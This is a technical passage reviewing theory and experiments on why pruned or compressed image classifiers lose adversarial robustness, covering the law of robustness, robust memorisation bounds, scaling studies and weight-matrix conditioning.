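If lost capacity causes the fall in robustness at high sparsity, robust classification must need some minimum number of weights. Several theorems bound that number. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) proves one of them, the law of robustness, for a wide class of models. The law implies that a network that fits noisy labels must become more sensitive to its input as it loses weights. The theorems show that robustness can require far more weights than ordinary fitting, but most of their bounds are too loose to predict the sparsity at which a real network fails.

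### Small networks under adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues expected robust classification to need larger networks because it requires a more complicated boundary between the classes. For example, a straight line may separate two groups of points but still cut through the squares around them that mark the permitted l∞ changes, so a boundary that avoids every square has to bend.

They tested this on MNIST with a small convolutional network, repeatedly doubling its size. They trained each version on clean images, on FGSM images and on PGD images, with a perturbation budget of 0.3. Two pooling steps shrink each image from 28 by 28 to 7 by 7 before the hidden layer, so most of the weights are in the connections into that layer.

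| Size | Filters in the two convolutional layers | Hidden neurons | Weights into the hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 4 | 64 | 12,544 |
| 2 | 4 and 8 | 128 | 50,176 |
| 4 | 8 and 16 | 256 | 200,704 |
| 8 | 16 and 32 | 512 | 802,816 |
| 16 | 32 and 64 | 1,024 | 3,211,264 |

The smallest networks learned to classify clean images accurately, but when trained on PGD images they gave every image the same label. Mądry and colleagues explain that a small network must sacrifice accuracy on clean images to gain any robustness. Larger networks reached lower loss on PGD images. According to Bubeck and Sellke, who read the values off the published plot, robust accuracy jumps from about 10% to about 90% near 200,000 parameters (size 4) and reaches about 95% near three million.

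Ye and colleagues pruned an MNIST network to about 13,000 weights, roughly as many as Mądry and colleagues' smallest network had, and it was robust. A minimum number of weights therefore can't explain this collapse.

### The law of robustness

The law applies to n training examples with d-dimensional inputs and partly random labels between −1 and 1. The noise level σ² is the average variance of the label given the input, which is also the mean squared error of the best possible predictor. For example, randomly flipping a tenth of a set of ±1 labels gives a σ² of 0.36. A model whose training error is below σ² has fitted some of the noise as well as the pattern.

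Suppose that a model f with p parameters has a training error at least γ below the noise level:

(1/n) · sum of (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² ≤ σ² − γ

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training data, its l2 Lipschitz constant satisfies:

Lip(f) ≥ C · (γ/σ) · √( nd / (p · log(1 + 60WJ/γ) + log(4/δ)) )

C depends only on how the inputs are distributed, and W and J describe the parameters. Apart from constants and logarithms, the bound is √(nd/p). It holds for every model in the class at once, so the training method doesn't matter. About n parameters may be enough to fit the data, but fitting them while keeping the Lipschitz constant small takes about nd parameters.

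The theorem has four conditions:

- The parameters lie in a region of diameter W, and moving them by a distance r changes the output by at most J·r for any input.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, or come from a mixture of k groups that each do, with 10⁴ · k · log(8k/δ) ≤ nγ².
- The noise level σ² is above zero.
- The dimension d is large compared with L²σ²/γ², where L is the Lipschitz constant under consideration.

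Isoperimetry means that a function with a small Lipschitz constant takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. Formally, for any bounded function with Lipschitz constant L and any t ≥ 0:

P( |f(x) − E[f]| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 · exp( −dt² / (2cL²) )

With d = 784 and c = 1, the probability that a function with L = 1 differs from its average by 0.2 or more is at most three in ten million. With L = 10, the right-hand side of the inequality exceeds one, so it doesn't limit the probability. Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere satisfy the condition, as do suitably scaled Gaussian distributions. The mixture version allows data in separate clusters, such as one for each class of image.

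### Why few parameters force a large Lipschitz constant

The simplest case is a model that must fit random labels of +1 and −1 exactly. If its output changes slowly, isoperimetry keeps the output close to one value for most inputs, so at least one of the two labels must be a rare output, with probability at most about exp(−d/L²). About half the examples have that label, so a fixed function fits all n examples with probability at most about exp(−nd/L²), ignoring constants.

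A model class contains many functions, and training can pick whichever fits best. If there are N of them, the chance that any one fits is at most N times as large:

N · exp(−nd/L²) = exp( log N − nd/L² )

This is tiny unless L² is at least about nd/log N.

Varying a network's weights can produce infinitely many functions, so the proof uses a finite grid of weight settings, fine enough that every network in the class behaves almost like one on the grid. With M values for each of p weights, the grid has N = Mᵖ settings, so log N = p · log M. Substituting this into the previous condition shows that L must be at least about √(nd/p), up to a logarithmic factor.

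The full proof allows an imperfect fit and uses the same counting step. For a model's training error to fall γ below the noise level, its outputs must correlate with the random part of the labels. Isoperimetry makes such a correlation unlikely for any one smooth function.

The rate can't be improved much for models in general. Bubeck and Sellke describe a function that puts a smooth bump at each training example. Storing this function takes n(d + 1) numbers, and its Lipschitz constant doesn't grow with n or d. With fewer parameters, one can first project the inputs onto p/n dimensions, but this brings them closer together and makes the bumps steeper. The Lipschitz constant is then about √(nd/p), the same order as the lower bound.

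### Counting the weights of a pruned network

For fixed data, the bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of weights.

| Sparsity | Share of weights kept | Lower bound relative to the dense network |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.41 times |
| 75% | 25% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10% | 3.16 times |
| 99% | 1% | 10 times |

Halving the number of weights raises the bound by 41%, however many the network has. Plotted against sparsity, the bound would seem to rise suddenly near the right-hand edge of the graph, just as HYDRA's decline looks sudden there. The law is therefore more consistent with a steady loss of robustness over successive halvings than with a true collapse.

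The table counts only the surviving weights as parameters. That is correct if one draws the mask at random before seeing the data, as Timpl and colleagues did. Magnitude pruning and HYDRA choose the mask after training on the data, so the mask itself can carry information about the labels. Bubeck and Sellke cover this case with a second version of the bound, for models in which at most s of the p parameters are nonzero. It replaces

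p · log(1 + 60WJ/γ) with s · log( p(1 + 60WJ/γ) )

There are at most pˢ ways to choose which s weights survive, so the choice adds at most s · log p to the count. This addition is small for a deep network because Bubeck and Sellke's estimate of J grows like a power of p, with the number of layers as the exponent. For 18 layers, the original logarithm is already more than 18 · log p, so choosing the mask adds less than 6% to the count and lowers the bound by less than 3%. At 99% sparsity, the bound would still be nearly ten times that of the dense network.

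The law therefore still applies even if one starts from a large network. Bubeck and Sellke reach the same conclusion about distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a large one. The small network can gain at most a factor logarithmic in the size of the large one.

The counting argument also covers the untrained networks of Fu and colleagues, in which only the mask is learned. Here N is the number of possible masks, and log N is about 0.69 per original weight at 50% sparsity, 0.50 at 80% and 0.06 at 99%, so extreme sparsity leaves little choice of mask.

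Each weight in a convolutional filter counts as one parameter in the theorem, even though the filter uses it at every position in the image. For networks with D layers, the general bound is about √(nd/(Dp)), so extra layers weaken it. Bubeck and Sellke show that this dependence on depth nearly disappears if the product of the layers' operator norms stays moderate.

### Pruned networks outside the law's reach

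The law applies only to networks that fit their training labels to below the noise level. Heavy pruning can prevent this, as in the sparsest Flying Bird networks, which lost robust accuracy even on their training images. A network that no longer fits its data can have a small Lipschitz constant with very few weights. A constant function, for example, has a Lipschitz constant of zero. The bound also does not apply if training stops before the network fits the noise, and Bubeck and Sellke connect this with the success of early stopping against robust overfitting.

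The law better matches naturally trained networks that kept their clean accuracy while losing robustness, such as Wang and colleagues' digit classifier. It would explain their loss of robustness if they still fitted the noise in their training labels, but test accuracy can't show whether they did.

Even then, the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant can rise without the constant itself changing. If the bound goes from 3 to 6 but the true constant is 80 both before and after pruning, the network is as sensitive as it was. The Lipschitz constant also measures the steepest change anywhere in the input space, while robust accuracy depends only on the network's behavior near test images. A network may be steep only in regions far from any image. The law uses l2 distances, whereas most of the experiments use l∞ attacks.

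The constants in the proof are too large for the theorem to apply to ordinary datasets. With one group of inputs for each of the ten digits and 95% confidence, the mixture condition requires at least 738,000 training examples, however noisy the labels, and MNIST has only 60,000. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) restates the theorem with explicit constants for a single group of inputs, and requires nγ² to be at least 4,096 · log(16/δ). At the same confidence, a dataset the size of MNIST would need γ, and therefore the noise level, to be at least 0.63. Flipping a tenth of the labels produces a noise level of only 0.36. The constants may be much larger than necessary, but as proved, the theorem gives a rate of growth without a usable number for MNIST.

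Some of the other conditions are hard to remove. Without a limit on the size of the weights, a single real number could encode any function in its digits, and the number of parameters would mean little. Bubeck and Sellke constructed a three-layer network that exploits this, but left open whether two-layer networks need the limit. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) takes up that question. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) studies the same problem without the condition on the inputs.

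The law is compatible with the norm argument of Pedley and colleagues, although the two seem to conflict. Pruning lowers an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, the product of layer norms, but according to the law it also raises a lower bound. Both bounds must hold for the same network, so if it keeps fitting noisy labels with fewer and fewer weights, the bounds eventually meet and the remaining weights have to grow. If those weights stay small, the network can't fit the labels as closely.

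### The comparison with MNIST and ImageNet

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with the results of Mądry and colleagues, in a discussion they call highly speculative. MNIST has 60,000 images of 784 pixels, so nd is about 47 million, far more than the three million parameters of the largest network. But real digits fill only a small part of the space of possible images, so Bubeck and Sellke replace the number of pixels with an effective dimension, roughly the number of independent ways the images vary. This has some theoretical support, because isoperimetry also holds on certain curved surfaces relative to the dimension of the surface.

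With an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law predicts that robust learning needs about one to ten million parameters. The robust networks had between 200,000 and three million. The older rule of one parameter per example predicts 60,000, so Bubeck and Sellke consider the law far more accurate.

The agreement is weaker than it looks because the assumed range for the effective dimension spans a factor of ten, which makes a rough match easy to get. The comparison also requires treating a few percent of test error as the noise level and assuming that high robust accuracy implies a small Lipschitz constant. The 13,000-weight network of Ye and colleagues had fewer parameters than even the older rule allows. MNIST doesn't meet the law's conditions, so this network doesn't refute the law, but it does show that the sizes in the plot were not the smallest possible.

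Bubeck and Sellke estimate that good robust models for ImageNet need 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the networks researchers were training robustly at the time had 0.1 to one billion. They therefore raise the possibility that robust ImageNet models didn't exist because the networks were too small. The estimate uses 14 million images and an effective dimension of a few thousand. They also cite a measurement that puts the effective dimension at about 40, which would give around 560 million parameters, well within the range of existing networks. They note that the scale of the data can make the relevant dimension larger than such measurements suggest, but the estimates are too uncertain to tell from the law whether a given ImageNet network has more weights than it needs for robustness.

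### Fitting training images robustly

Another group of theorems does not assume label noise. A network memorises a dataset if it gives every training example the right label, and robustly memorises it if it also keeps that label for every permitted change to the input. Below, N is the number of training examples, and "about" leaves out constant and logarithmic factors.

*On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2021) showed that about √N parameters are enough for ordinary memorisation of N points. Fewer are not enough, because a ReLU network with P parameters can produce every possible labelling of at most about P² points. For N = 60,000, √N is about 245. The construction uses so few parameters by making each weight extremely precise, so that it stores many bits of information.

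Robust memorisation seems to need more parameters than ordinary memorisation. For two well-separated classes, with N training examples of dimension d, Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, built networks with about Nd weights that tolerate any change smaller than a quarter of the distance between the classes. They also proved that some datasets require at least about √(Nd) weights. For a dataset the size of MNIST, these numbers are 47 million and 6,900, so the true requirement could lie almost anywhere between them.

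Yu, Gao and Zhang (2024), in *Optimal Robust Memorization with ReLU Neural Networks*, extended the positive result to any number of classes and to the largest possible l∞ budget. If λ is the smallest distance between two examples with different labels, no network can be robust at a budget of λ/2, because the permitted regions around those examples would touch. For every smaller budget μ, they construct a robust network in three steps:

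1. For each training example, compute how far the input lies outside the box of permitted changes around that example, adding up the excess over all pixels.
2. Start from the example's label, a positive number, and subtract the excess multiplied by label/(λ − 2μ). The result equals the label inside the box and is zero or less inside the box of any example from another class.
3. Output the largest of these results, or zero if all are negative.

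The network has (N − 1)(12d + 5) + 2 nonzero parameters, which comes to 565 million for MNIST. It has 120,001 layers and a width of 2,353. A dense network with the same depth, and that width in every layer, would have around 660 billion weights, so the construction is about 99.9% sparse. A very sparse network can therefore be perfectly robust on the training set if enough weights remain and they are in the right places.

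A larger budget requires larger parameters in this construction, but not more of them. With λ = 1, the multiplier in the second step is 5 times the label at a budget of 0.4 and 50 times the label at 0.49. For two classes, Yu and colleagues have another construction that avoids such large weights but needs more parameters by a factor of log d.

Finding a small robust network can be hard even when one exists. Yu and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether any two-layer network of width two can robustly memorise a given dataset, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. This result covers only tiny networks, but it is consistent with the failed training runs on MNIST.

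### How the requirement grows with the perturbation radius

*The Cost of Robustness* (Kim, Moon and Yun, 2025) shows how the number of parameters needed depends on the size of the permitted change to an input. The paper measures that size by the ratio ρ, which is the l2 radius of the change divided by half the distance between the closest examples with different labels. Robustness ranges from almost none when ρ is near 0 to the most that any network could have when ρ is near 1.

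Their main results count every entry in the weight matrices, including zeros. An appendix counts only nonzero weights, which is the right count for a pruned network:

| Ratio ρ | Nonzero parameters that suffice, up to logarithms |
|---|---|
| Up to 1/(5N√d) | √N + d |
| From there to 1/(5√d) | N · d^(1/4) · √ρ + d |
| Above 1/(5√d) | N · d · ρ² + d |

In the first range, robust memorisation needs no more parameters than ordinary memorisation. The result for the second range allows errors on an arbitrarily small share of the permitted changes, so an attacker might still find a change that causes an error. In the third range, doubling the radius quadruples the number of parameters.

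The first range is tiny for real data. With N = 60,000 and d = 784, it ends at a ratio of about 0.0000001 and the third range begins at 0.007, so almost any perturbation budget of practical interest falls in the third range. The next table evaluates the formulas in that range, ignoring constants and logarithms, so its values are useful mainly for comparing rows.

| Ratio ρ | Nonzero parameters that some datasets require | Nonzero parameters that always suffice | Neurons that some datasets require in the first hidden layer |
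|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 246 | 470,000 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 283 | 11.8 million | 196 |
| 0.9 | 562 | 38.1 million | 636 |

The number of parameters that suffices grows 81-fold between the first row and the last, while the number proved necessary only doubles. The requirement may therefore rise steeply for sparse networks, but this hasn't been proved. Kim and colleagues report that their bounds match for every ratio when the input dimension is at least comparable to the number of examples, but MNIST doesn't meet this condition because it has far more images than pixels.

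The last column is exact because it comes from a separate result that the first hidden layer may need at least ρ² · min(N − 1, d) neurons. The proof uses a dataset in which the origin has one label and d points, one on each axis at distance 1 from the origin, have another. If the first layer has m neurons, the input can move in at least d − m independent directions without affecting any of them. At least one of the axis points must lie within √(m/d) of the space that these directions span. If the permitted changes are large enough to cover that distance, an attacker can make this point and the origin produce the same first-layer output, so the later layers must give them the same label.

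This width requirement affects structured and unstructured pruning differently. Removing whole neurons narrows the layer, but removing single weights can leave every neuron in place, so the requirement disappears when Kim and colleagues count only nonzero weights. *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization* shows that for small radii, a width logarithmic in the number of examples can be enough. Kim and colleagues report that this result holds for ratios up to about 1/√d.

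All these lower bounds concern the worst dataset of a given size. Real images may be much easier, so a pruned network with fewer parameters than the number that always suffices may still be robust.

### Robustness on unseen images

Classifying test images robustly could require a far larger network than memorising the training images robustly. Li, Jin and colleagues prove that robustly separating some pairs of classes requires a network whose size grows exponentially with the input dimension, even though a flat boundary separates those classes perfectly on clean data.

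The proof places points in a regular grid on a flat surface, then shifts each one slightly above or below it. The direction of the shift is the point's label. A classifier for clean data only has to check which side of the surface a point is on. But an attacker can erase this difference by pushing any point back onto the surface, so a robust classifier has to determine the label from the point's position in the grid. A grid with ten positions along each of nine directions has a billion points, each with an arbitrary label, and the network needs enough parameters to represent any such pattern of labels.

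The theorem applies for arbitrarily small perturbation radii and for most kinds of model. Li, Jin and colleagues suggest this could explain why adversarially trained networks do much better on training images than on test images. But the bound doesn't distinguish dense networks from pruned ones. For 784 dimensions and classes 0.1 apart, the formula without its constant gives more than 10¹³⁰ parameters, far more than any network has.

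The labels of real images are presumably less arbitrary than those in the grid. If the data lie on a surface with k intrinsic dimensions, the required number of parameters grows exponentially with k instead of d. Li, Jin and colleagues cite work that reduced MNIST images to about ten dimensions. With k = 10 and the same separation, the lower bound on the number of parameters is about 2, again without the constant. Depending on which dimension one uses, the theory can imply that the task is impossible for any network or place no limit on network size.

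### Larger networks in practice

Experiments on dense networks generally support the idea that adversarial training works better in larger networks. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) scaled a network by factors from 0.5 to 2 and trained each version with and without adversarial examples. Among the adversarially trained versions, larger networks were consistently more robust to single-step attacks and, with some exceptions, to iterative attacks. *Parametric Noise Injection* (2018) likewise found that larger adversarially trained ResNets were more robust to FGSM and PGD.

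In the 2016 experiment, networks of intermediate size were the most robust when trained without adversarial examples. The paper suggests that robustness improves until a network is large enough to overfit. Robustness also rises and then falls as naturally trained classifiers are pruned. Because the 2016 networks were dense, part of that pattern might come from the number of weights rather than from any special effect of zeros.

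Mądry and colleagues also found that larger naturally trained networks resisted single-step attacks better, mainly when perturbations were small. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) disputes that such gains are real. It reports that wider networks resisted gradient-based attacks better but were more vulnerable to Carlini and Wagner's optimisation-based attack, and it attributes the apparent gain to smaller gradients.

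Comparisons between architectures are less consistent. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) studied networks that label every pixel of a photograph. Attacks affected a network with 1.5 MB of weights about as much as one with 512.6 MB, and neither the largest nor the most accurate network was the most robust. The small network had a different design, with many connections that skip layers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. The adversarially trained networks of Huang and colleagues also give reason for caution about judging the effect of size by comparing architectures.

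*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) looks for a limit to the gains from size. It combines tests of how people classify images with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to how performance changes with quantities such as network size. The paper cites earlier work arguing that more computation alone is not enough for adversarial robustness.

Ye and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks of different sizes from scratch. Starting from the narrowest network, they roughly quadrupled the number of weights at each of four steps, and robust accuracy rose successively by 8.1, 2.5, 2.3 and 2.0 percentage points.

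## Extreme pruning and badly conditioned weight matrices

A heavily pruned network may have enough weights and still be fragile if they are badly distributed. *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number* (Feng and colleagues, 2025) combines this idea with the norm explanation. Feng and colleagues agree with Guo and colleagues that sparsity lowers an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, but argue that extreme sparsity also makes weight matrices ill-conditioned, meaning that the matrices stretch some inputs far more than others. They report large gains from a training penalty meant to prevent this. Compressed networks do often contain ill-conditioned matrices, but the evidence that these matrices cause the loss of robustness is weaker.

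### Condition number and rank

The singular values of a weight matrix are the factors by which it stretches vectors along a set of perpendicular directions. The largest, σmax, is the l2 operator norm. The condition number compares it with the smallest:

κ(W) = σmax / σmin

A matrix that stretches every direction equally has a condition number of 1. For a square matrix with σmin above zero, the condition number limits how much a relative change in the input can grow. A perturbation δ changes the output Wx by at most σmax‖δ‖, and the output itself has a length of at least σmin‖x‖, so

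‖Wδ‖ / ‖Wx‖ ≤ κ(W) · ‖δ‖ / ‖x‖

If a weight matrix has a condition number of 100, a 1% change in its input can change its output by up to 100%. Halving every weight doesn't change the condition number, so this measure avoids one objection to the norm explanation, which is that smaller weights can also mean smaller margins.

Pruning can make the smallest singular value zero by emptying a row, which holds the weights into one neuron, or a column, which holds the weights from one input. For example, removing the two smallest weights gives:

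[[1, 0.3], [1, −0.3]] becomes [[1, 0], [1, 0]]

The larger singular value stays at 1.41, and the smaller one falls from 0.42 to 0. The rank, which is the number of independent directions that reach the output, falls from 2 to 1, and the condition number rises from 3.3 to infinity.

Random pruning rarely removes every weight in a row until sparsity is very high, though empty rows appear at lower sparsity in narrow layers than in wide ones. The table shows the expected number of empty rows if each weight has the same independent chance of removal.

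| Sparsity | Empty rows in a 64 by 64 layer | Empty rows in a 512 by 512 layer |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1 | Practically 0 |
| 95% | 2.4 | Practically 0 |
| 99% | 34 | 3 |
| 99.5% | 46 | 39 |

A matrix can also lose rank without an empty row, such as when two neurons each keep only one weight, from the same input. Magnitude pruning and retraining will produce different numbers, but a sharp rise at extreme sparsity is plausible for them too.

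The condition number of a matrix that has lost rank depends on the definition. Dividing the largest singular value by the smallest gives infinity, but some papers divide by the smallest nonzero singular value, which gives the pruned matrix above a condition number of 1, lower than before pruning. Neither value is a good guide to the matrix's robustness. The layer now ignores the second input, so an attacker can't use it either. Losing that input matters only if the network needed it to tell the classes apart.

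### Strong and weak directions

Two small layers show when bad conditioning does harm. The layer diag(1, 1) leaves both input coordinates unchanged, while diag(1, 0.01) multiplies the second by 0.01. Both have a largest gain of 1, but their condition numbers are 1 and 100. In each network, the next layer adds the two outputs, and the sign of the sum determines the predicted class. The table gives the minimum l2 perturbation that changes the class for two inputs.

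| Layer | Condition number | Input (1, 0) | Input (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| diag(1, 1) | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| diag(1, 0.01) | 100 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

With the weight matrix diag(1, 0.01), an input whose signal lies in the weak direction is extremely fragile, because an attacker can perturb it along the strong direction. An input whose signal lies in the strong direction is more robust than it would be with diag(1, 1). A high condition number therefore makes a layer fragile only for inputs that depend on its weak directions, and training may leave few such inputs.

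Feng and colleagues relate the Lipschitz constant L of a layer to its condition number by an inequality:

½ · L / ‖W‖ ≤ κ(W)

This inequality doesn't force the condition number to rise as pruning shrinks the weight norm on the left. The Lipschitz constant of a linear layer is its operator norm, which shrinks along with the weights, and the left side never exceeds 1. A condition number is never below 1, so the inequality holds for every linear layer, dense or pruned. For example, diag(1, 1) and diag(1, 0.01) both satisfy it, although their condition numbers are 1 and 100. The claim that extreme pruning damages conditioning therefore depends on measurements.

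### Where the idea came from

Singh, Sinha and Krishnamurthy (2018), in *Neural Networks in Adversarial Setting and Ill-Conditioned Weight Space*, proposed that ill-conditioned weights contribute to adversarial vulnerability in general. They trained unpruned networks with a penalty on the difference between WᵀW and the identity matrix, where W is a layer's normalised weight matrix. The difference is zero when the columns of W are perpendicular and of length 1, which makes all its singular values equal.

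The table shows their results for a small convolutional network on MNIST. Its clean accuracy was about 99% in every case.

| Training | Highest condition number of any layer | Accuracy under FGSM at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 17.56 | 79.12% |
| Natural, with penalty | 3.73 | 87.59% |
| Adversarial | 121.78 | 95.27% |
| Adversarial, with penalty | 23.49 | 96.56% |

In both natural and adversarial training, the penalty lowered the condition number and raised accuracy under attack. But the adversarially trained network was much more robust than the naturally trained one, even though its condition number was seven times as high. The condition number is therefore a poor basis for comparing the robustness of networks trained in different ways.

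A layer's shape alone can also produce a high condition number. Singh and colleagues found a condition number of 996 in a naturally trained network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, but a 256 by 256 matrix of independent normal random weights has a median condition number of about 940 before any training.

The penalty also raised the naturally trained convolutional network's accuracy against a repeated FGSM attack, from 20.47% to 46.35% at a budget of 0.1, but only from 0.70% to 3.22% at 0.15. The FGSM results after adversarial training are less reliable. With the penalty, accuracy rose from 96.56% at a budget of 0.1 to 97.90% at 0.3. True robust accuracy can't rise with the budget, because an attacker allowed 0.3 can still use any perturbation allowed at 0.1. The single-step attack must have missed damaging perturbations at the larger budget.

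Singh and colleagues also showed that weak directions can make a network insensitive to large changes in its input. They altered a picture of a 0 along the weakest direction of a weight matrix until it looked different, then limited the pixels to valid brightness values. The ordinary network was still 91.6% confident that the picture was a 0, while the network with the penalty was 45.4% confident. This problem differs from an adversarial attack, which relies on small changes having a large effect.

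### Penalties for pruned networks

Wei, Xu and colleagues applied the idea to pruning before Feng and colleagues did, in *Learning Extremely Lightweight and Robust Model with Differentiable Constraints on Sparsity*. Xian Wei co-wrote both papers, so they aren't independent evidence. When Wei, Xu and colleagues pruned individual weights from VGG-16, the condition number jumped once sparsity passed roughly 90%, and robust accuracy dropped sharply. They conclude that bad conditioning caused the drop, but having too few weights left could also have caused it, since that shortage would worsen over the same range.

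Their training method adds three penalties to the adversarial loss. The first promotes sparsity. The second limits the squared Frobenius norm, which equals the sum of the squared singular values, and so keeps the largest singular value from growing too much. The third uses the logarithm of the product of the squared singular values to discourage any of them from approaching zero. The second and third are both needed. For example, the singular values of diag(1, 1) and diag(10, 0.1) have the same product, but the sum of their squares is 2 for diag(1, 1) and about 100 for diag(10, 0.1).

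Feng and colleagues kept only a penalty on the Frobenius norm and a sparsity constraint that smooths the distribution of weights. But a Frobenius penalty can be lower for a worse-conditioned matrix. For example, diag(1, 1) has a squared norm of 2 and a condition number of 1, while diag(1, 0.01) has a squared norm of about 1 and a condition number of 100. Shrinking all the weights by the same factor also lowers the penalty without changing the condition number.

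*Supplementary Material for Learning Extremely Lightweight and Robust Model with Differentiable Constraints*, by Wei and colleagues, describes a related weakness of this penalty, which is that rescaling a ReLU network's layers can change it without changing the network's outputs. If two successive layers each had a squared norm of 1, doubling the weights in one and halving those in the other would raise their total penalty from 2 to 4.25. Wei and colleagues chose the logarithm in their other penalty to reduce this dependence on scale.

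Feng and colleagues report that, for a WideResNet-28-10 trained on CIFAR-10, their Frobenius penalty raised accuracy under AutoAttack, a strong attack, from 49.92% to 54.09% at 90% sparsity and from 45.61% to 53.54% at 95%. Going from 90% to 95% sparsity, which halves the remaining weights, lowered accuracy by 4.3 points without the penalty and 0.6 points with it. The improvement is substantial, but the comparison can't show whether it came from better conditioning or smaller weights, because the penalty acts directly on the size of the weights.

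The paper also reports a rise from 68.68% to 72.76% under PGD, which is hard to reconcile with the 57.63% under PGD in its main table. The 15-point gap suggests that the tests used different images, attacks or perturbation budgets, so the four-point gain can't be combined with the AutoAttack results as if they came from the same experiment.

### How much of the decline the penalties prevent

Wei and colleagues tested compression up to 200x, or 99.5% sparsity, and compared their method with HYDRA, Sehwag and colleagues' method for learning which weights to keep. The table shows VGG-16's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and its robust accuracy under ten-step PGD at 8/255.

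| Compression ratio | HYDRA | Wei and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| 10x | 75.7% / 46.2% | 76.6% / 46.3% |
| 20x | 74.5% / 44.9% | 75.8% / 45.6% |
| 100x | 69.8% / 40.2% | 70.0% / 41.3% |
| 200x | 62.4% / 35.5% | 64.3% / 37.5% |

As compression rises from 10x to 200x, robust accuracy falls by 10.7 points with HYDRA and by 8.8 points with the penalties. If the penalties kept the matrices well conditioned, as intended, most of the decline has another cause. At 20x compression, or 95% sparsity, the penalties improve robust accuracy by only 0.7 points, far less than the eight points that Feng and colleagues report for the WideResNet at that sparsity.

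Even the two points gained at 200x may not come from conditioning. Wei and colleagues also replaced each large fully connected matrix with a combination of two small ones, which cut VGG-16's first fully connected layer from 8.39 million weights to about 6,000. At a fixed total size, this could leave more weights for the convolutional layers. At high compression ratios, they pruned those layers with a procedure based on HYDRA.

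The gains were larger where HYDRA nearly failed to learn. On SVHN at 200x, HYDRA reached 32.9% clean and 23.1% robust accuracy, compared with 73.1% and 34.7% for Wei and colleagues' method. ATMC, which combines pruning with factorisation and low-precision weights, reached 70.0% and 30.7% without the conditioning penalties, so most of HYDRA's shortfall seems avoidable without them.

Wei and colleagues found a similar contrast in a small transformer for image classification, at 10x compression and under FGSM at 4/255. Robust accuracy was 36.45% with HYDRA and 56.98% with their method, and clean accuracy was 54.56% and 80.52%, respectively. Of the images that each network classified correctly before the attack, 67% were still classified correctly under attack with HYDRA and 71% with the other method. Wei and colleagues attribute HYDRA's poor results to lost rank. They may well be right, but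 the main harm was to clean accuracy, and sensitivity to perturbations changed much less.

### Measurements in low-rank networks

Two groups that share no authors with these papers measured conditioning in networks compressed by another method, low-rank compression. This method replaces a large weight matrix with a product of smaller ones, which limits its rank from the start but doesn't set individual weights to zero.

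Savostianova, Ceruti and colleagues (2023), in *Robust low-rank training via approximate orthonormal constraints*, tracked the condition numbers of LeNet5's weight matrices during training on MNIST. The condition numbers grew moderately in the full network but exploded in three kinds of low-rank network with 80% fewer parameters. The researchers suggest that some singular values grow very large to make up for the missing parameters. Their method resets any singular value that falls outside a narrow band around the root mean square of all the singular values. This limits the condition number without simply shrinking the matrix, so it is a better test of the effect of conditioning than a Frobenius penalty.

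The table shows results for naturally trained VGG16 networks on CIFAR-10. The attack is FGSM at 0.006, or about 1.5/255.

| Network | Parameters removed | Limit on condition number | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | None | 90.87% | 46.40% |
| Orthogonal (Cayley SGD) | 0% | 1 | 89.65% | 45.08% |
| Orthogonal (projected SGD) | 0% | 1 | 85.84% | 41.24% |
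| Simple low-rank | 50% | None | 89.95% | 38.56% |
| Low-rank with limit | 50% | 1.1 | 91.17% | 52.12% |
| Low-rank with limit | 50% | 1 | 91.31% | 41.57% |
| Simple low-rank | 80% | None | 88.06% | 32.34% |
| Low-rank with limit | 80% | 1.1 | 90.63% | 37.60% |
| Low-rank with limit | 80% | 1 | 90.54% | 42.37% |

At both levels of compression, limiting the condition number gave higher accuracy under attack than simple low-rank training. But robustness didn't follow the condition number closely. Uncompressed networks with a condition number of 1 did no better than the ordinary one, and tightening the limit from 1.1 to 1 lowered accuracy under attack by more than ten points at 50% compression but raised it by nearly five at 80%. In Savostianova and colleagues' MNIST tests, the two orthogonal training methods both produced condition numbers of exactly 1, yet at a perturbation budget of 0.06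 one network kept 94.97% accuracy and the other 62.60%.

In *Dynamical Low-Rank Compression of Neural Networks with Robustness under Adversarial Attacks*, Schotthöfer, Yang and Schnake (2025) penalised the spread of the squared singular values. The penalty is zero when all the singular values are equal, whatever their size, but shrinking a matrix with unequal singular values also reduces it. In VGG16 networks with about 95% fewer parameters, trained on the UCM image dataset, the penalty raised accuracy under an l2 version of FGSM from 72.41% to 78.68%. Clean accuracy rose by less than a percentage point, so most of the improvement came from better resistance to the attack.

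They also give singular values for one layer of VGG16, which show how hard it is to separate conditioning from norm size.

| | Ordinary network | Low-rank network without penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | 1.86 | 2.78 |
| Smallest singular value | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Condition number | 1.97 | 3.38 |
| Accuracy under l2 FGSM at 0.3 | 54.96% | 43.39% |

Schotthöfer and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to the higher condition number. But the low-rank layer's largest singular value, which is its operator norm, rose by 49%, while its smallest fell by only 13%. The larger norm could also explain the loss of robustness.

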